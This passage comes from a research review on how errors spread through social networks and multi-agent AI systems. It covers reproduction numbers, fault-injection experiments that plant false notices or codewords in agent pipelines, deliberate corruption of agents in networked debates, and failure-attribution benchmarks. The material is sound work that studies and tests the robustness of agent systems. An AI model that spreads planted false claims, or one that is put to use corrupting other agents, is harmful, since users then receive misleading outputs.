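where k is the average number of followers and σ is the standard deviation. If everyone has about the same number of followers, the right-hand side is close to 1. If the standard deviation is three times the average, it is 0.1, and an r of 0.5 is well above it. Most cascades still end at once, but a few reach a hub before they die out, and the hub exposes a very large audience.

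As in the five-agent star, an average over all members hides the effect of the hubs. A next-generation matrix would account for them, but social media researchers seldom know enough about the network to build one.

Other studies find that misinformation sharing is also concentrated in a few accounts. In Grinberg and colleagues' *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (2019), 0.1 percent of users in a sample of American voters accounted for nearly 80 percent of shares from fake news sources. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* found that fake and extremely biased news made up 25 percent of tweets linking to news outlets, but only 12 percent after adjusting for how active each user was. Yang, Pierri and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, describe misinformation "superspreaders" on Twitter and Facebook, many of them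 verified accounts of low-credibility sources.

This concentration is a problem for R even if nobody has an unusually large following. When one account posts 500 false stories, it creates 500 seeds. Treating those posts as transmissions between users would overstate contagion. An average over all users would also misrepresent both the prolific account and the many people who share no false stories.

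### Why true and false stories leave similar trails

In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), the best-known comparison of true and false news, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral studied about 126,000 rumour cascades that some 3 million people spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The top 1 percent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. In an earlier research brief of the same title (2017), which summarised the work, they estimated that false news was 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, after controlling for many other factors.

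Vosoughi and colleagues also found that false stories spread through more generations than true ones, and to more people within a single generation. Cascade size could explain both differences, because bigger cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever they contain. When Juul and Ugander (2021) matched true and false cascades by size in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared.

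A simple epidemic model would predict this if false news were just more infectious. In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains why. Suppose a cascade in a very large, well-mixed population involves exactly four people. Under the SIR model, this takes three infections and four recoveries. Each event is an infection with probability p, which depends on R0, or a recovery with probability 1 − p. Every order of events that produces four cases has the same probability, p³(1 − p)⁴. R0 therefore affects how often a cascade stops at four people, but not the distribution of shapes among cascades of that size.

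A moderate difference in infectiousness can lead to a large difference in cascade size. When R is below one, the average cascade in this model includes 1 / (1 − R) people. If true stories had an R of 0.5 and false stories had an R 70 percent higher, or 0.85, true cascades would average 2 people and false cascades 6.7.

The result is one of the clearest successes for epidemic thinking, because the model explains what researchers had seen as several separate findings. It doesn't hold for every comparison, though. When Juul and Ugander matched the petitions, news, videos and pictures from Goel and colleagues by size, differences in shape remained, so those kinds of content must differ in something besides infectiousness.

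Some later work has blurred this distinction. *Tracking evolving communities in fake news cascades using temporal graphs* (2026) repeats the claim that false news spreads faster and more broadly, and cites Juul and Ugander as evidence that cascades of similar size can have very different structures. Juul and Ugander found this for different kinds of content, but they found that true and false news cascades of similar size had similar structures.

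A more serious difficulty is that the cascade shapes are partly guesswork. Twitter's data credits every retweet to the original author, even if the user saw it through someone else. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed more than 40,000 of Vosoughi and colleagues' cascades under different assumptions about whom people copy. Some versions gave more weight to accounts with many followers, and others to accounts that had posted recently. For cascades with about 100 or more posts, two reconstructions of the same cascade usually shared less than a fifth of their links. In 122 of 135 statistical comparisons, the reconstruction method significantly changed the distribution of depth, breadth or structural virality.

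Goel and colleagues were more confident in their reconstructions, estimating that they had identified the right source 95 percent of the time. In about three-quarters of cases, they could use Twitter's retweet records or a credit in the tweet. For the rest, they assumed that users copied the most recent post in their feed, which was right 79 percent of the time when they tested it on official retweets. DeVerna and colleagues reply that nobody can fully validate such methods without records of what users actually responded to.

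This leaves some doubt about Juul and Ugander's result, because a reconstruction method that makes the same assumptions about true and false stories may make their cascades look more alike than they were. Cascade sizes don't depend on the reconstruction, so the finding that false stories spread further is more secure.

The average number of reposts per post doesn't depend on who prompted each repost either. A cascade of n posts contains n − 1 reposts, so the average is (n − 1)/n. This is below one for every finished cascade, even the largest: 0.99 for a cascade of 100 posts and 0.9999 for one of 10,000. A useful R has to describe how a cascade grows while most people still haven't seen the item.

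### Comparing interventions

Epidemic models may be more useful for choosing between policies than for measuring R. For example, an error in the estimated number of contacts will affect the predictions for two policies in a similar way, so it may not change which one looks better.

In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander concludes from the matched cascades that limiting hubs or flagging long chains will slow true and false news equally if both spread through similar structures. Ugander prefers measures that specifically make false news less infectious, such as asking people to consider whether a story is accurate before they share it. Psychologists had found that this reduced the sharing of false news but not of real news.

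Limits on hubs can greatly reduce the spread of false news, but they do the same to true news, so whether they are "ineffective", as Ugander calls them, depends on the goal. Suppose r is 0.5 and the standard deviation of follower counts is three times the average, so that large outbreaks are possible when r is above 0.1. Halving the chance that people share a false story reduces r to 0.25, which is still above the threshold. Limiting hubs until the standard deviation equals the average, without changing the average, would raise the threshold to 0.5, which r does not exceed.

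*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2022) used a model inspired by epidemiology to compare several policies, applying it to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 American election. It found that commonly proposed measures were unlikely to do much on their own, but combining them could substantially reduce the spread.

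A platform would find it hard to run this comparison as an experiment, because it can't replay an election under different rules. The model's results still depend on its assumptions. It can estimate what would happen if a policy reduced sharing by a given amount, but evidence that the policy has this effect must come from elsewhere. A model also has to represent whatever the policy changes. A model that assumes random mixing can't be used to compare banning a hub with banning an ordinary account, because it treats all accounts alike.

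### Forecasting a new item

It's much harder to predict how far a particular story will spread. Large cascades are so rare that a forecaster who never predicted one would nearly always be right. In Goel and colleagues' data, "viral hits" occurred at a rate of about one in a million.

R gives limited help in identifying the few items that spread widely. In the simulation that best matched the data, every item had the same infectiousness and the same r of 0.5, yet some cascades ended with the first post and others reached tens of thousands of people. The difference came from chance and the position of the accounts involved. Real stories surely differ in appeal, so this model can't prove that success is pure luck, but it shows that even knowing R exactly would leave much of the outcome unpredictable.

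Predictions may improve once a cascade has started. *Citation Cascade and the Evolution of Topic Relevance* (2020) mentions earlier work that found strong evidence that five classes of features can predict future growth. These predictions use more information than a single reproduction number. They also address a different question, because the item has already found some readers.

### When one exposure isn't enough

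Most epidemic models treat each exposure as a separate chance of infection, so if one exposure to a claim convinces 10 percent of people, two will convince 19 percent. In *complex contagion*, people adopt something only after they've seen it from several sources. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) argues that this is common for risky, costly or controversial behaviour. A single link between distant groups can carry a disease from one to the other, but it may not carry a behaviour that needs confirmation.

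A reproduction number (R) based on a single seed error can be badly wrong when agents need to hear a claim from more than one source before adopting it. Suppose that each agent in a fully connected mesh of five needs to hear it from two others. One seed error leads to no further adoptions, so R appears to be zero. But if two agents start with the error, the other three all adopt it in the next round.

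*Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion*, by Dodds and Watts, describes a model with memory of past exposures that covers a range from disease-like spread to spread that needs several exposures. The obstacle is data rather than mathematics, because the model needs information about how people respond to a first, second and third exposure, which a single average can't supply.

R may also change as a message gets further from its source. Liang (2021), in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades*, argues that users influence each other less in the later generations of a cascade, while *homophily*, the tendency for similar people to be connected, explains more of the sharing. If so, an R estimated near the source would overstate later contagion.

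The message may also change as it spreads. A retweet is an exact copy, but a scientific paper that cites another usually adds or alters something. *Citation Cascade and the Evolution of Topic Relevance* warns that these changes can become substantial after several generations of citation.

Juul and the mathematician Steven Strogatz studied how far a change to a message might travel by asking how many later cases descend from a randomly chosen case in an epidemic. In large networks, the probability of having d descendants falls roughly as 1/d² when d is large. Most cases have few descendants, but a few have so many that they dominate the average. A new version of a message can therefore have a large expected reach even if it's no more infectious than the original. Memes that people altered while sharing them on Facebook followed a similar pattern.

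### The argument over the metaphor

Some researchers object to the comparison with disease altogether. In *Autopsy of a Metaphor*, Simon and Camargo (2021) criticise the word "infodemic", which became popular during the COVID-19 pandemic. They argue that information doesn't spread like a virus and that the term lumps together different kinds of social behaviour. People look for information, interpret it and decide what to do with it, but they don't choose whether to catch a virus in this way.

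In *Misinformation on Misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and Acerbi (2023) warn against treating exposure or sharing as proof of belief. A person may share a false story to mock it, to warn others or because it's funny. Counting shares as infections will then exaggerate how many people have been misled. It can also miss people who believe a story but never share it.

Modellers knew of many such differences long before the pandemic. *The power of a good idea*, which applies epidemic models to the spread of ideas, points out that people usually acquire and pass on ideas deliberately, and that no equivalent of the immune system clears an idea from someone's mind. It says the most important difference is that acquiring new ideas is usually an advantage, so people may seek them out rather than try to avoid them as they would a disease. The paper expects important differences in the results but still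 considers the models worth using.

This is a reasonable position if the modeller is clear about what counts as a case. An equation for the number of people who have posted a link doesn't depend on those people being passive or believing what they post. The critics' objection is much stronger when someone uses the equation to estimate how many people a story has deceived, or assumes that stopping the story from spreading would change their minds.

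### Which problems should carry over to agents?

Hubs should matter for agents as they do for people, because many agent systems pass most of their messages through one coordinating agent. Repeated exposure is also likely to matter, because an agent in a mesh or a system with shared memory can receive the same false claim from several others in one round. Each message may have a separate chance of persuading the agent, or the agent may treat agreement among the others as confirmation. Errors would spread differently in these two cases, and an experiment that always starts with one wrong agent could miss the effect of agreement.

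Content that changes as it spreads may be a bigger problem with agents than with people on social media. Agents summarise, calculate and draw conclusions, so their messages are more like scientific citations than retweets. A search for the original wording will therefore often miss later versions of an error, as it would have with the Boeing figure.

Other difficulties may be easier to overcome with agents. It is hard to tell whether a Twitter user believes a claim, but researchers often don't need to know what an agent believes, because the test for adoption described earlier uses only the agent's inputs and outputs.

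Developers can also record every message in an agent system, including who received it and when. DeVerna and colleagues had to guess whose post a user had seen, whereas a complete log shows what each agent read. The log doesn't always show which message persuaded the agent, especially if several contained the same claim, but researchers can run the system again with one of those messages removed. They can also plant the same error a hundred times to see how much the outcome varies, which they can't do with a real news story.

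These advantages depend on having access to the system. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) uses an archive of posts from MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, and reconstructs cascades from phrases of two to five words that appear in posts by different agents. It treats the earliest post with a phrase as the source, and tests whether agents become more likely to adopt a phrase after repeated exposure. But two agents can easily use the same two words without either having read the other, and an agent can repeat a phrase without accepting the claim. Researchers who study agents on an open platform may therefore face much the same problems as those who studied people on Twitter.

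## How far does a planted error travel in experiments?

Researchers often measure how far an error spreads by planting one. They introduce a known mistake at a chosen point and compare the outcome with that of an unaltered run, a method called *fault injection*. Engineers have long used it to test how computer systems cope with failures. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, notes that many faults are too rare or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

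In some experiments on AI agents, every agent adopted the planted error, while in others the agents corrected most of one another's mistakes. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the agents that received an error had anything to check it against.

### Where the error enters

Xie and colleagues planted the same error in systems built with six popular frameworks. Each system had three or four agents, with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. The error was a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. The researchers put it in the instructions of the first agent to act, then counted how many agents adopted it.

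In five of the six systems, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, a four-agent chain built with LangChain, an average of 89.2 percent of agents adopted it. The systems included reviewers, but they didn't reliably stop the spread.

The arrangement of the agents mainly affected how fast the notice spread. In chains, it moved one agent at a time. In stars, adoption jumped as soon as the hub accepted the notice, because the hub writes to every other agent. In meshes, where all agents read a shared conversation, the notice reached every agent almost immediately.

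Nearly every system ended at 100 percent, so these results can't show which arrangement is safest. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues planted the notice in either the hub or an outer agent of two star systems. The notice reached every agent in both systems when it started in the hub, but when it started in an outer agent, adoption averaged only 15.9 percent in the system built with CrewAI and 9.7 percent in the one built with LangGraph.

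An outer agent can reach the others only through the hub, so a hub that ignores the notice protects everyone else. This explains only part of the gap between hub and outer agent. If these systems also had four agents, and the percentages are again shares of agents, an outer agent that always adopted its own planted notice would bring the average to at least 25 percent. The averages are lower, so in many runs even the agent with the notice can't have adopted it. Perhaps a reviewer has little reason to mention where the data is, while a hub needs to know in order to assign the work. The gap therefore depends on both how likely the first agent is to use the error and how likely the others are to copy it.

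Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as later work builds on them. They counted the rounds of contaminated messages before someone intervened, and found an average of 1.0 for an intervention at step 2 and 3.9 at step 6. But this number would rise for any error that persists, even if it became no harder to correct. Testing the claim would require comparing how often early and late corrections fail.

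*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) describes a related experiment in which one agent makes frequent mistakes rather than just one. Across six systems and four kinds of task, performance fell least, by 5.5 percent, in a hierarchy where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other. It fell by 10.5 and 23.7 percent in the two other structures.

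This result could be consistent with the finding that a star is extremely vulnerable at its hub. The faulty agent may usually be a subordinate, whose superior can compare its work with someone else's. A hierarchy would then defend well against most faulty agents but poorly against a faulty leader. The two experiments also measure different things, since a system can complete its task even if several agents have adopted an irrelevant false claim.

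### Rings, meshes and hubs

Jamshidi compared three arrangements of six agents: a ring, a fully connected network, and a *scale-free* network, in which a few agents have a large share of the links. The agents discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Jamshidi deliberately corrupted some agents or the system that checked their claims, so the results don't describe ordinary mistakes.

The table includes an *amplification factor*, the rate of false claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first. A value above one means false claims became more common.

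| Arrangement | Defence | Reproduction number (R) | Amplification factor | "Cascade size" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | No | 0.86 | 1.18 | 2.1 |
| Ring | Yes | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| Fully connected | No | 1.13 | 1.37 | 4.8 |
| Fully connected | Yes | 0.81 | 1.01 | 2.5 |
| Scale-free | No | 1.21 | 1.45 | 5.6 |
| Scale-free | Yes | 0.92 | 1.12 | 3.2 |

All three measures rank the arrangements in the same order, with the scale-free network worst and the ring best. The defence improved every value. But in several cases R was wrong about whether false claims would spread or die out. An R below one should mean that they die out, yet they increased by 18 percent in the undefended ring, where R was 0.86, and by 12 percent in the defended scale-free network, where R was 0.92. Jamshidi's R is an average of modelled probabilities, so these results show a failure of that method and don't show how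 a direct count would have done.

The cascade sizes are hard to interpret. They can't be counts of distinct agents, because the value reaches 7.6 in the six-agent system when Jamshidi uses a heavier attack.

False claims also increased more in larger systems and longer discussions. Without the defence, the amplification factor rose from 1.18 with three agents to 1.61 with twelve. The rate of false claims was 8.2 percent after one round and 16.1 percent after ten. But in runs without an attack, the amplification factor was 0.94, so discussion slightly reduced the rate of false claims.

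Other evidence suggests that each message has less influence in a dense network. To calibrate their model, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in groups of five agents and ran 20 trials for each arrangement. They estimated that an agent's chance of picking up the codeword from one sender in one round was 0.92 in a chain, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a fully connected mesh. Even so, 98 percent of the agents in the mesh had the codeword after five rounds, compared with 92 percent in the chain. Each agent in the mesh could copy it from any of four others over several rounds.

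A meaningless codeword can test whether agents copy a message, but not whether they believe it. The result may still help explain why researchers disagree about dense networks. Chataigner and colleagues' planted bias changed fewer decisions in dense networks, while Jamshidi's false claims were more effective in the fully connected network than in the ring. Extra links weaken the influence of each message but increase the number of messages. If agents easily resist a claim, the right answers they receive from others may outweigh it. If they tend to accept it, repeated exposure may persuade them.

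### Counting new adoptions directly

Niu and colleagues came closest to measuring R as epidemiologists define it, because they counted how many neighbours adopted a false claim directly from the first agent. A third of exposed neighbours adopted it, whether each of the six agents had two, four or five neighbours.

That constant third came from the experiment's design. Each agent was a copy of the model grok-4.3 and answered a question about a fictional situation. It had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90 that pointed to the right answer, then received a neighbour's false report with a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher stated reliability, or said it was unsure if the two were equal. Two of the six private sources had stated reliabilities below 0.80, so a third of exposed agents adopted the false claim.

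Niu and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following, which doesn't measure how easily agents accept false claims in ordinary work, but the design does isolate the effect of the connections between agents.

They let the claim spread until it stopped in 12 of the 36 tasks. The results show how little an R above one can mean in a small network:

| Neighbours per agent | Average adoptions directly from the seed (36 tasks) | Average total adoptions (12 tasks) | Average number of generations (12 tasks) |
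|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1.667 | 1.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1.667 | 1.0 |

With five neighbours, the spread always ended after one generation, although the average of 1.667 would suggest sustained growth in a large population. The first agent had already reached everyone, and each agent answered only once, so those that had rejected the claim couldn't accept it later.

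Increasing the number of neighbours from four to five raised the first-generation average by 25 percent but did not change the total. In both networks, the claim eventually reached all the agents with weaker sources, and the extra links only made it arrive sooner. In the ring, agents with better sources could keep the claim from reaching agents that would have accepted it, so fewer adopted it overall.

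### What kind of error it is

An error's form can matter as much as its position. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of fault in a chain of calculations, where each stage needs the previous stage's result. They then repeated the test with the same calculations presented as a loan application that passes from an intake officer to a risk analyst, a compliance officer and a manager. Each percentage below comes from 30 runs with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

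| Planted fault | Correct final answer, plain arithmetic | Correct final answer, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous instructions | 30% | 40% |
| Polluted context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting outputs from earlier agents | 0% | 0% |
| Acting too early | 0% | 0% |

The model did the calculation itself when a tool failed in the arithmetic version, and it sometimes guessed what ambiguous instructions meant. It never recovered from the last three faults, which Chen and colleagues call "latent". The results were similar for a smaller and a larger Claude model, although the larger one, Opus 4.8, got the right answer in 10 percent of runs with conflicting outputs.

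A wrong number in the context is harder to notice than a failed tool call because it can look like any other input. Telling the model to try again didn't help with latent faults like this, since the fault was still there on the second attempt. But the model often recovered when Chen and colleagues gave it the correct value from the previous stage to compare against and let it fix the problem. In a separate test of latent faults and ambiguous instructions, the model overcame 67 percent of them with the correct value and 8 percent without it.

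Chen and colleagues also measured each error's *cascade radius*, the number of later stages that it corrupts. They ran 750 tests on chains of three to seven stages. Failed tool calls had a radius of zero at every length. For the other four faults, the average radius grew steadily:

| Stages in the chain | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cascade radius | 0.93 | 1.85 | 2.80 | 3.63 | 4.67 |

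This growth is partly built into the task, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If each calculation uses the previous result, one wrong number will make all the later ones wrong, even if the model does the arithmetic correctly. The three latent faults always had the largest radius the design allowed, the number of stages minus two. The averages are slightly lower only because the model sometimes recovered from ambiguous instructions. In a written report, later sections may not use the wrong figure, so a longer pipeline wouldn't necessarily have a larger radius.

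These tests also used a single agent that worked through the stages in turn, with faults planted in its prompts to imitate problems between agents. MAS-FIRE, a 2026 test suite by Jia and colleagues, uses actual multi-agent systems. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the suite covers 15 kinds of fault within and between agents, and plants them by altering prompts, responses or message routes. It scores how reliably a system copes with each fault but doesn't count how many stages the fault reaches. Researchers therefore have no experiment that combines MAS-FIRE's broad test of faults in real systems with the measure of distance used in the artificial chain.

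### When agents talk each other out of it

Communication between agents can spread corrections as well as errors, and several experiments suggest that spreading corrections can be the larger effect.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate questions about common sense, general knowledge and ethics. Some of the agents first read a false passage that supported a wrong answer, but none had instructions to deceive the others. To measure the effect of debating, Becker and colleagues compared the debate with a simple vote among three agents that answered separately. The same number of agents had read the passage in both setups.

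When only one agent had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On ethics questions, debate was worse for all three models tested, by 7 to 12 percentage points when it also ended in a vote. Two agents that haven't read the passage can outvote the misinformed one if they answer separately, but in a debate the misinformed agent may persuade one of them and create a majority for the wrong answer.

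When two or all three agents had read the passage, the result usually reversed. A vote among separate answers preserved the majority's mistake, while debate let agents reconsider. Debate improved accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points over the vote, although one model, Llama-3.3, did worse on common-sense questions. Debate can therefore spread an error that few agents start with and correct one that most of them share.

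Becker and colleagues also looked at how the wrong answer spread from a single misinformed agent. That agent gave the intended wrong answer in the first round in only 30 to 64 percent of debates, so it often resisted the error itself. The other two agents switched to its answer an average of 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate. If each switch counts as a new adoption, the reproduction number was well below one.

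The misinformed agent disagreed with others much more often than uninformed agents did, which gave it more chances to convince them. But an uninformed agent was no more likely to change its mind when it disagreed with the misinformed agent than when it disagreed with another uninformed agent.

True information often spread better than false information. On common-sense questions, giving one of three debating agents a passage that supported the right answer produced 48 to 81 percent of the benefit of giving it to all three. Misinforming one agent produced only 25 to 28 percent of the harm of misinforming all three. The difference was smaller on general-knowledge questions, and one model showed none. The debates used only false passages that two other models had judged effective at supporting the wrong answer, so a typical false passage would probably do less harm.

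In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) studied agents' own mistakes rather than planted ones. Two small models from 2024, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answered multiple-choice questions separately, then read each other's reasoning and revised their answers. On cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 corrected 20 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. Its accuracy rose from 60 to 93 percent, which implies 58 questions.

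Phi-3 had a lot to gain because Gemma-2 started at 88 percent. Gemma-2, the stronger model, also rose to 93 percent after reading Phi-3's reasoning. On networking questions, Phi-3 improved from 83.7 to 91.8 percent, but Gemma-2 fell slightly, from 90.8 to 89.8 percent. The percentages imply 98 questions, so Gemma-2's decline is a difference of one answer.

Some of these changes might have happened without any communication, because a model may notice its own mistake when it rechecks its answer. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) describes a test for this that saves each agent's first answer, then has the agent revise it once with another agent's message and once without. The difference between the two revisions shows the message's effect.

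### Three agents, one draft

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results for correction in *Hallucination Cascade*, a separate study from Jamshidi's network experiment. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about topics such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all earlier drafts. The main results concern errors that arose naturally.

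A score from 0 to 1 measured how poorly the claims in each draft were supported. In the three-agent chains, it fell from an average of 0.422 for the first draft to 0.272 for the last. Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one draft to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still false | 21.3% |
| Closer to the truth | 19.4% |
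| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Further from the truth | 7.3% |
| "Overcorrected", with accurate content lost or distorted | 3.8% |
| Changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Later agents corrected or improved more than half of the claims and made few worse. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9 to 76.9 percent. The agents seem to have removed some accurate details along with the errors.

The order of the models explains part of the improvement. In the main runs, each model's average score matches the average for one position, so GPT-5.3 appears to have always written the first draft, DeepSeek-V3 the second and LLaMA-3-70B the third. The last draft could therefore be better only because a different model wrote it. Jamshidi and colleagues tested this by changing the order. When GPT-5.3 went last, its drafts scored 0.326 and 0.338, compared with an average of 0.418 when it went first. When LLaMA went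 last, the scores were 0.263 and 0.271. Reading earlier drafts seems to help, but a good part of the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 came from the change of model.

### Why the results differ

The agents that corrected errors usually had information of their own. In the debates and the multiple-choice tests, every agent saw the original question and might already have known the answer. The agents that wrote about DNA or vaccines could use what they had learned in training. By contrast, the agents in Xie and colleagues' systems probably couldn't find out whether a data source had moved. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, where most planted errors survived, the later agents couldn't see the company filings.

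Most of these comparisons are between experiments that differ in many other ways. The best direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who changed only whether the model received the correct earlier value. Whether Niu and colleagues' agents adopted the claim also depended on the quality of their private sources, though the instructions largely determined that result.

If this explanation is right, a more capable model won't always be more resistant. It may be better at spotting a false statement about photosynthesis, but it can't detect that a plausible number differs from the one in a document it has never seen. This would fit the finding that three Claude models of different strengths were almost equally unable to resist latent faults.

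Results conflict on whether longer exchanges make errors worse. False claims became more common with each round in Jamshidi's undefended networks, but less common with each draft in *Hallucination Cascade*. One reason may be that Jamshidi's networks were under attack, while the chains in *Hallucination Cascade* contained ordinary mistakes. When Jamshidi ran the networks without an attack, the rate of false claims also fell slightly.

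The experiments also measure different things. Xie and colleagues followed one error and counted the agents that adopted it, while the other two studies measured the overall rate of false or unsupported claims. One measure can rise while the other falls. Suppose each of four agents starts with five mistakes of its own, and discussion removes all of them except one, which everyone adopts. The number of false claims falls from 20 to four, but the number of agents holding the surviving error rises from one to four. A user would receive a report with fewer mistakes, but no agent would be left to dispute the remaining one.

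## Can the spread of an error be counted reliably?

The reproduction number R is an average of counts, so it is only as reliable as the rule for deciding which agents have adopted an error. Errors that arise naturally are especially hard to count, because a researcher who didn't plant the error must work out where it began and which agents passed it on.

### One false sentence, three counts

Suppose five agents plan deliveries from a brief that falsely states, "The Leeds warehouse closed in March." We could judge whether each agent has adopted the claim by *exact repetition* of the sentence, by *entailment* (the output implies the claim), or by *reliance* (the output would be unsupported without it). Entailment and reliance are the two halves of Xie and colleagues' test.

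| What the agent writes | Exact repetition | Entailment | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brief says "The Leeds warehouse closed in March", but today's stock report lists it as open. Leeds will supply Bradford. | Yes | No | No |
| The Leeds warehouse has been shut since March, so Hull will supply York. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Leeds warehouse shut in March. Cardiff will supply Bristol, as it always has. | No | Yes | No |
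| Hull will supply Bradford. | No | No | Yes |
| Wakefield deliveries will cost £400 more because the lorries must come from Hull. | No | No | Yes |
| **Cases** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

Only one agent repeats the sentence exactly, and that agent rejects it. Xie and colleagues' full test gives four adoptions, because either entailment or reliance is enough. All five agents read the sentence in the brief itself, so it could directly cause from one to four adoptions, depending on the test.

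Reliance is the hardest test to apply. Someone who reads "Hull will supply Bradford" in the log can only guess whether the agent would have chosen Leeds if it had not read the false sentence. To find out, a researcher has to remove the false sentence and run the agent again.

Calculating R also requires attributing each case to a sender. If two agents pass the same claim to a third, the third may still adopt it when either message is removed, because the other message is enough. Crediting both senders in full would count one adoption twice. A researcher could credit the earlier sender or give each sender half a case, but has to choose a rule before counting.

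### What two experiments counted

Xie and colleagues warn that matching words misses errors that an agent has absorbed, but they fitted their model to codeword trials that relied on exact matching. An agent counted as affected only if its output contained the exact codeword, including capitalisation. They chose a meaningless codeword so that the results wouldn't depend on whether agents could recognise a false claim.

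The model's predictions came close to the observed curves, but each fit had two adjustable parameters and only four average values to match, so a close fit was fairly easy to achieve. Agents also had no reason to reject the codeword, since it was neither true nor false, so even a good fit describes copying rather than belief. In the main version of the model, the fitted chance of dropping the codeword was at most 2.5 percent per round in every arrangement. The near-zero values that make Xie and colleagues' formula for R unreliable may therefore be a property of codewords rather than of errors.

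Niu and colleagues counted adoptions of an actual false claim, but the design fixed the adoption rate because grok-4.3 always chose the source with the higher displayed reliability score. If the false report had displayed a score of 0.70 instead of 0.80 and the model had followed the same rule, no agent would have adopted the claim, and R would have been zero in all three networks. With a score of 0.95, every exposed agent would have adopted it, and R would have been 2, 4 and 5.

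### Working backwards from a failure

Researchers usually study natural errors by searching the record of a failed run, called a *trace*, for the mistake that caused the failure. Many use Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed attempts to answer questions from two benchmarks for AI assistants. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The other 126 come from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of specialists. For each run, human annotators named the responsible agent and the "decisive" step, the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

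Wang and colleagues took 88 of their 95 failed runs from this collection. For each run, one instance of Claude read the whole trace and identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. It then recorded each "hop", a point at which a later step reused the mistaken information. The median distance from the original fault to the visible symptom was 5 hops, with a range of 2 to 8.

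If one agent relies on its own mistake three times, that counts as three hops but no new cases, because no other agent has adopted the mistake. We therefore can't convert the median into a value of R, or even into a number of affected agents.

The origins are uncertain. Wang and colleagues did not have human annotators repeat the work, but they compared Claude's origins with the decisive steps in Who&When. The two matched exactly in 40 of 88 runs, while Claude chose an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. An earlier origin isn't necessarily wrong, because a plan may contain a bad assumption several steps before an agent acts on it. But the choice of origin changes how far the error appears to have travelled. In the records of 26 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault had also reached the failure, so there was no single seed error to follow.

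The two systems also failed in different ways:

| | Magentic-One (29 runs) | CaptainAgent (59 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Median steps from origin to symptom | 18 | 5 |
| Error began when an agent made something up | 7% | 39% |
| Error began before work started, usually with a garbled task | 0% | 20% |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |

An average over both systems would describe neither well. The figure of 18 steps also needs some caution. Wang and colleagues searched all 58 Magentic-One traces in Who&When and found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The filter thus partly determined when these runs ended, and so how far the symptom was from the origin. In 21 of the 25, human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator.

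### How often current methods find the source

Several groups have tried to automate *failure attribution*, which means identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) presents one of the most recent methods, which uses a model to estimate which earlier steps each step depends on, then checks whether the receiving agent correctly used the information from those steps.

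In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest-apart birthplaces of American presidents. An agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. The misreading is a new error, while any later use of it is transmission. A count for R has to separate the two, because an agent that makes its own mistake didn't get it from the agent before it.

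Guo and colleagues tested their method on natural failures from Who&When and on planted ones from Who&When Pro. Who&When Pro is larger, with 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. The table shows how often the method agreed with the labels.

| System | Errors | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
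| CaptainAgent | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Magentic-One | Planted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN | Planted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| MetaGPT | Planted | 65.4% | 65.4% |

Other methods do about as well. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its best combination of techniques identified the agent responsible for a failure with 72.3 percent accuracy and the step with 50.0 percent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

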